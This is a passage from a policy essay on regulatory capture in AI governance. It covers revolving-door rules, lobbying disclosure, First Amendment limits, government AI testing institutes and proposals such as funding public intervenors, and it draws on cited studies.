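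Officials can also avoid the restrictions. A one-year federal restriction on contacting a former agency applies only above a salary threshold. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, examined the records of 22 million federal employees and found an unusually large number earning just below the threshold in 35 agencies. They estimate that 31 per cent of regulators in these agencies accepted about $11,000 less in pay, on average, to avoid the restriction. *Sorting for K Street* reports similar behaviour among congressional staff and finds that those who stayed below the threshold were more likely to become lobbyists.

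Waiting periods are harder to design for AI because agencies need people who have worked at AI companies and may want to return. In Kalmenovitz and colleagues' model, ending the federal restriction would increase recruitment by only 0.1 per cent, but the effect could be larger for AI specialists, who have unusually good offers elsewhere. In a small sample, Law and Long found that utility commissioners left office about three years sooner when the law barred them from working on their old cases. An AI agency could limit the effect on recruitment and retention by barring former engineers from contacting it for clients while letting them do research at a company. This would do little to stop officials from being lenient towards companies where they hope to do research.

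### What lobbying disclosure changes

Legislators accept disclosure more readily than a waiting period, perhaps because disclosure does so little. *Incremental Lobby Reform*, a history of state lobbying laws, finds that legislators preferred disclosure to other reforms because it had little effect on their relationships with lobbyists.

The most favourable evidence comes from Flavin (2014), *Citizens' opinions are represented more equally by elected officials*, which found that states with stricter lobbying rules gave more equal weight to the opinions of rich and poor citizens. The study compared state policies with opinion surveys from 2000, 2004 and 2008, according to Baylor University's *Wealthy Citizens Have More Clout*. But states where poorer citizens already had more influence may have been more willing to pass strict rules. The finding also concerns lobbying rules in general, so it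 cannot show the effect of disclosure alone.

LSE's *Paradoxically, stricter lobbying laws can actually hurt transparency* (2019) argues that stricter rules can backfire. This could happen if people who influence officials arrange their work to avoid having to register as lobbyists.

Disclosure also helps people most when they can act on it quickly. Suppose lobbyists have to report every meeting within a day, and they file 500 reports in the week before a vote on the testing duty. A developer's staff could find out which legislators a safety group had met and visit those legislators before the vote. A small watchdog group might not finish reading the reports until the following month. A language model could now search the reports for either side, but the small group would still have fewer people to send to the legislature.

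If lobbyists had to publish the wording they proposed, journalists and researchers could compare it with later amendments. That would provide better evidence of influence, although the requirement might lead lobbyists to make more suggestions by phone.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

The First Amendment protects free speech and the right to petition the government, and lobbying usually involves both. The Supreme Court upheld a federal lobbying disclosure law in 1954. City Ethics' *Winter Reading*, a review of work by the legal scholar Rick Hasen, reports that most courts had also allowed waiting periods and bans on campaign contributions from lobbyists, but that it was less clear whether a state could regulate campaigns that urge the public to contact legislators. The review is more than a decade old, and the law has become less certain since. In 2024 a federal appeals court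 ruled against Missouri's two-year ban on lobbying by former legislators and their staff.

A cap on how much an AI company may spend on lobbying would probably be even less likely to survive a constitutional challenge. It would also limit safety groups and their donors, and could stop a company from explaining a real fault in a bill. Paying for legislative staff or a public advocate avoids the constitutional problem because it adds a voice without restricting anyone else's, but the legislature that funds these offices can also cut their budgets.

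### Governments' own AI specialists

Since 2023 several governments have hired their own staff to test AI models. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, and the United States created a similar body, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The EU's AI Office followed in 2024. In 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff, and the AI Office had more than 125 staff in total, including lawyers, economists and administrators. By comparison, leading developers employ thousands of people.

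A government needs fewer engineers than a developer, since checking a test takes fewer people than building a model, but some of them must be very good. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service, but leading companies could offer experienced researchers several times as much, including shares. Von Knebel warns in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, that understaffed regulators come to rely on the companies they oversee for information and even for staff.

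Access to companies' models and documents matters as much as pay. The British institute has relied on developers' agreement to test their models, so a company could respond to criticism by offering less access. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models, with fines for companies that refuse. These formal powers are closer to a consumer advocate's right to a utility's evidence, but they achieve little without specialists who know what to ask for.

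These bodies could affect a rule by showing that a proposed test works, or that a company's objection to it is wrong. No published study appears to have measured whether they have done so. Comparing governments with and without such bodies would be difficult, because there are few of them and the governments that created them were already unusually interested in AI safety.

### Measures that researchers have only recommended

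Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for AI research, stricter ethics rules and better access to officials for civil society groups. They based these proposals on interviews and did not test them. The brief for Mila describes several arrangements that governments already use in other fields, though without evidence that they make rules less dependent on industry:

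- Canada's energy regulator pays nonprofits and individuals to prepare evidence for its hearings.
- Two Peruvian regulators publish a table of the comments they receive, with reasons for accepting or rejecting each one.
- Britain and Singapore exchange staff between government and companies. This brings in expertise, but a visiting employee may favour the company she will return to.
- Expert panels are cheap and quick to set up, but companies may dominate them. An EU panel on AI ethics had only four ethicists among its 52 members, and it removed its proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens.

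Canada's payments come closest to a measure with evidence behind it, the consumer advocate, because both put an opposing expert in front of the people who decide. The payments could also improve the quality of public comments. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Bridging the Participation Gap* examined 52,715 comments on five US climate and energy rules and found that the overwhelming majority of individuals' comments came from mass campaigns. With $50,000 from the agency, a small safety group could hire an engineer for a few months to analyse one clause of the testing duty. But the agency would have to choose which groups to pay, and it might prefer those that caused it the least trouble.
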